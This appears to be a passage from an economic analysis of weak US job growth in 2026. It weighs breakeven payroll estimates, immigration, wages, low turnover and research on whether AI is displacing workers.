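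Estimates of the breakeven for 2026 differ mainly because economists disagree about immigration. The Kansas City Fed's estimate was 150,000 jobs a month using a population projection from January 2024, 77,000 using one from September 2025, and 29,000 assuming no immigration. Foran and Palucci estimated 30,000 to 40,000 in *A Somber Equilibrium* (June 2026). In November, Morgan Stanley estimated about 50,000. Murray and Vidangos's estimate falls from 57,000 in the last quarter of 2025 to 5,000 in the last quarter of 2026.

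The table shows how much a year of 48,000 new jobs a month would change the unemployment rate at different breakevens.

| Breakeven, jobs a month | Basis | Change in unemployment rate over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | Kansas City Fed, January 2024 projection | Up 0.7 points |
| 77,000 | Kansas City Fed, September 2025 projection | Up 0.2 points |
| 50,000 | Morgan Stanley | Almost none |
| 31,000 | Murray and Vidangos, average for the year to September 2026 | Down 0.1 points |
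| 0 | No growth in the labour force | Down 0.3 points |

Hiring of 48,000 a month could therefore accompany rising, steady or falling unemployment. Unemployment fell by a little under 0.3 percentage points between September 2025 and September 2026, which implies a breakeven of roughly 10,000. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 50,000 looks too high for that year, though the unemployment rate also comes from a survey and some of the fall could be chance.

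Employ America's *Estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey* used a more careful version of this method, adjusting for age and for people with more than one job, and also arrived at about 10,000 a month for late 2025. But an estimate that works backwards from employment cannot show that immigration was the reason the economy needed few new jobs, and Employ America warns that other changes may have contributed. For example, the breakeven also falls when people give up looking for work. There is little sign of that in the BLS figures for October, when the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job was little changed at 6 million.

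Estimates based on population data have a different weakness. The Chicago Fed's *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target* (2026) found that breakeven estimates for the immigration surge of 2022 to 2024 differed by up to 66,000 jobs a month, depending on the population figures used. Voluntary departures are even harder to count than arrivals. An error of 66,000 jobs a month today would be larger than the difference between a breakeven of zero and one of 50,000.

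If the breakeven is close to zero, November's loss was unremarkable. Murray and Vidangos wrote that a monthly loss would be almost as likely as a gain, and that employment could fall by as much as 100,000 in one or more months of 2026. If the breakeven is 50,000, November fell 56,000 short. That would be worrying if it continued, but it is well within the survey's margin of error for one month.

### What wages reveal about the shortage

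When workers are scarce, employers usually have to pay more. But average hourly pay rose only 3.0% over the year to November, less than prices did. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the jobs report "shockingly weak" and noted that wage growth was the lowest in more than five years.

Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the same report "awesomely strong", arguing that the economy could not create many jobs because most people who wanted one already had one. He believes a shrinking labour force is increasingly unable to meet employers' demand for workers. Slow wage growth is the best evidence against that view.

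Slow wage growth is weaker evidence against Kelly's explanation, because immigrants are customers as well as workers. Suppose 100 workers leave a town, and their spending had supported 80 jobs in its shops and services. Employers are then short of only 20 workers, so they have little reason to raise pay. Lower immigration can therefore reduce job growth without making employers compete much harder for workers. Still, wages are growing more slowly than prices, which suggests that demand for workers has weakened as well.

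### Employers that neither hire nor fire

Economists at Goldman Sachs and elsewhere call the US job market "low-hire, low-fire". Foran and Palucci describe few layoffs offsetting weak hiring, which keeps unemployment steady even though jobs are hard to find.

Slow immigration can explain a low net gain in jobs, but not most of the drop in the hiring rate. That rate was about 3.9% in 2019, half a point higher than now, and half a point is about 800,000 people a month. Kelly's whole shortfall is only 107,000. Most of the drop must come from lower turnover. When fewer people quit or lose their jobs, employers have fewer to replace.

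Low turnover suits people who have jobs but is hard on those looking for one, especially young people seeking their first. In October, 778,000 of the 7.1 million unemployed had never worked. The teenage unemployment rate was 13.9%, although it is always far above the average. About 2 million people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. The national unemployment rate can stay low while these groups struggle, because they are a small part of the labour force.

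High interest rates may be one reason employers are cautious. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak report to interest rates and inflation. But construction employment rose by 124,000 over the year to October, and manufacturing has gained 101,000 jobs since December 2025, even though high rates should hurt these industries most because their customers often borrow to buy. Rainey credits AI investment for the growth in manufacturing, so spending on data centres may be hiding some of the harm that high rates do elsewhere.

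Other measures of labor demand are mixed. Job openings reached 7.7 million in October, the most since May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). That is slightly more than one opening for each unemployed person, which suggests employers still want to hire. But hires fell by 104,000 that month. The number of people working part-time because they couldn't get full-time hours rose by 339,000, to 4.8 million, and nearly all of the increase was due to slow business.

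Weak demand has probably contributed to slow job growth, but is unlikely to be the main cause. The unemployment rate fell, whereas it would have risen by almost a percentage point in a year if the labour force had kept growing at its 2023 pace while employers added only 48,000 jobs a month.

### Whether AI is replacing workers

Studies of AI and jobs disagree, partly because they examine different groups of workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations by how much of the work AI can do. After allowing for changes that affected all of an employer's staff, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers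 in the same occupations was stable or growing.

That is a large effect on a small group. If 2.5 million people in that age group worked in the most exposed occupations, a 13% fall would be about 325,000 jobs over nearly three years, or about 10,000 a month. This is less than a tenth of Kelly's shortfall, and some of those young people will have found other work.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but the study found no measurable change in their earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. It followed people through 2024, when most used chatbots rather than AI agents that can finish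 long tasks alone. It is also less informative about young people who never got hired.

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings found that the mix of US occupations changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than it had when the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. They found no clear disruption to the job market as a whole. This is consistent with the ADP study, because a national measure could easily miss losses among a few million young workers.

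All three studies use data from before the autumn of 2025, and AI has improved greatly since then. More recent figures show that the information industry, which includes software publishing, film and telecommunications, lost 120,000 jobs in the year to September 2026, and finance lost 107,000. Both falls are larger than the margin of error. Together they average 19,000 a month, so even if AI had caused every one of these losses, it would explain less than a fifth of Kelly's shortfall.

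Professional and business services, which also employ many people whose work AI can do, have added 269,000 jobs since October 2025. That industry and finance led the rise in job openings in October (Irwin 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). An occupation's exposure to AI doesn't by itself predict job losses. As Indeed Hiring Lab points out, the new BLS measure of exposure covers work that AI could help people do as well as work it could take over.

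If AI were replacing workers widely, it should also raise unemployment, at least until people found new jobs, and speed up productivity growth. Unemployment has fallen, and was only 2.6% among people with a bachelor's degree in October. Output per hour rose 2.1%, which is respectable but at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI may be making it harder for some young graduates to start a career, but there is little evidence that it is a main reason for low job growth nationally.

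### The jobs figures and the stock boom

Low job growth is weak evidence about the AI stock boom, because a lack of new workers would have kept it low with or without the boom.

The end of the boom could still lead to job losses. Construction and manufacturing together added about 200,000 jobs in the year to October, or 17,000 a month, and data centres account for an unknown part of that. Losing those gains would reduce monthly job growth by a larger share now than when employers were adding 150,000 jobs a month.

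Payrolls would also be a poor early warning of a recession caused by falling AI shares. According to an analysis the Federal Reserve (2026) published in May, with a breakeven near zero, employment will often fall in months when the economy is growing normally. In *Monetary Policy in a Slow (to No) Growth Labor Market*, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly recommends watching measures that allow for the size of the labour force, such as the unemployment rate and the hiring rate. A clear rise in unemployment would be a much more serious sign than another small loss of jobs.

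Weak job growth can help share prices for a while because it makes the Federal Reserve less likely to raise interest rates. The Straits Times reported that traders reduced their bets on further increases in 2027 after the November report.

The evidence on AI and employment bears more directly on Capital Economics' case, because Vicky Redwood doubts that AI can displace workers fast enough to pay for the investment. Her doubt would be weaker if AI were already the reason for low hiring, but researchers have so far found small effects on employment.
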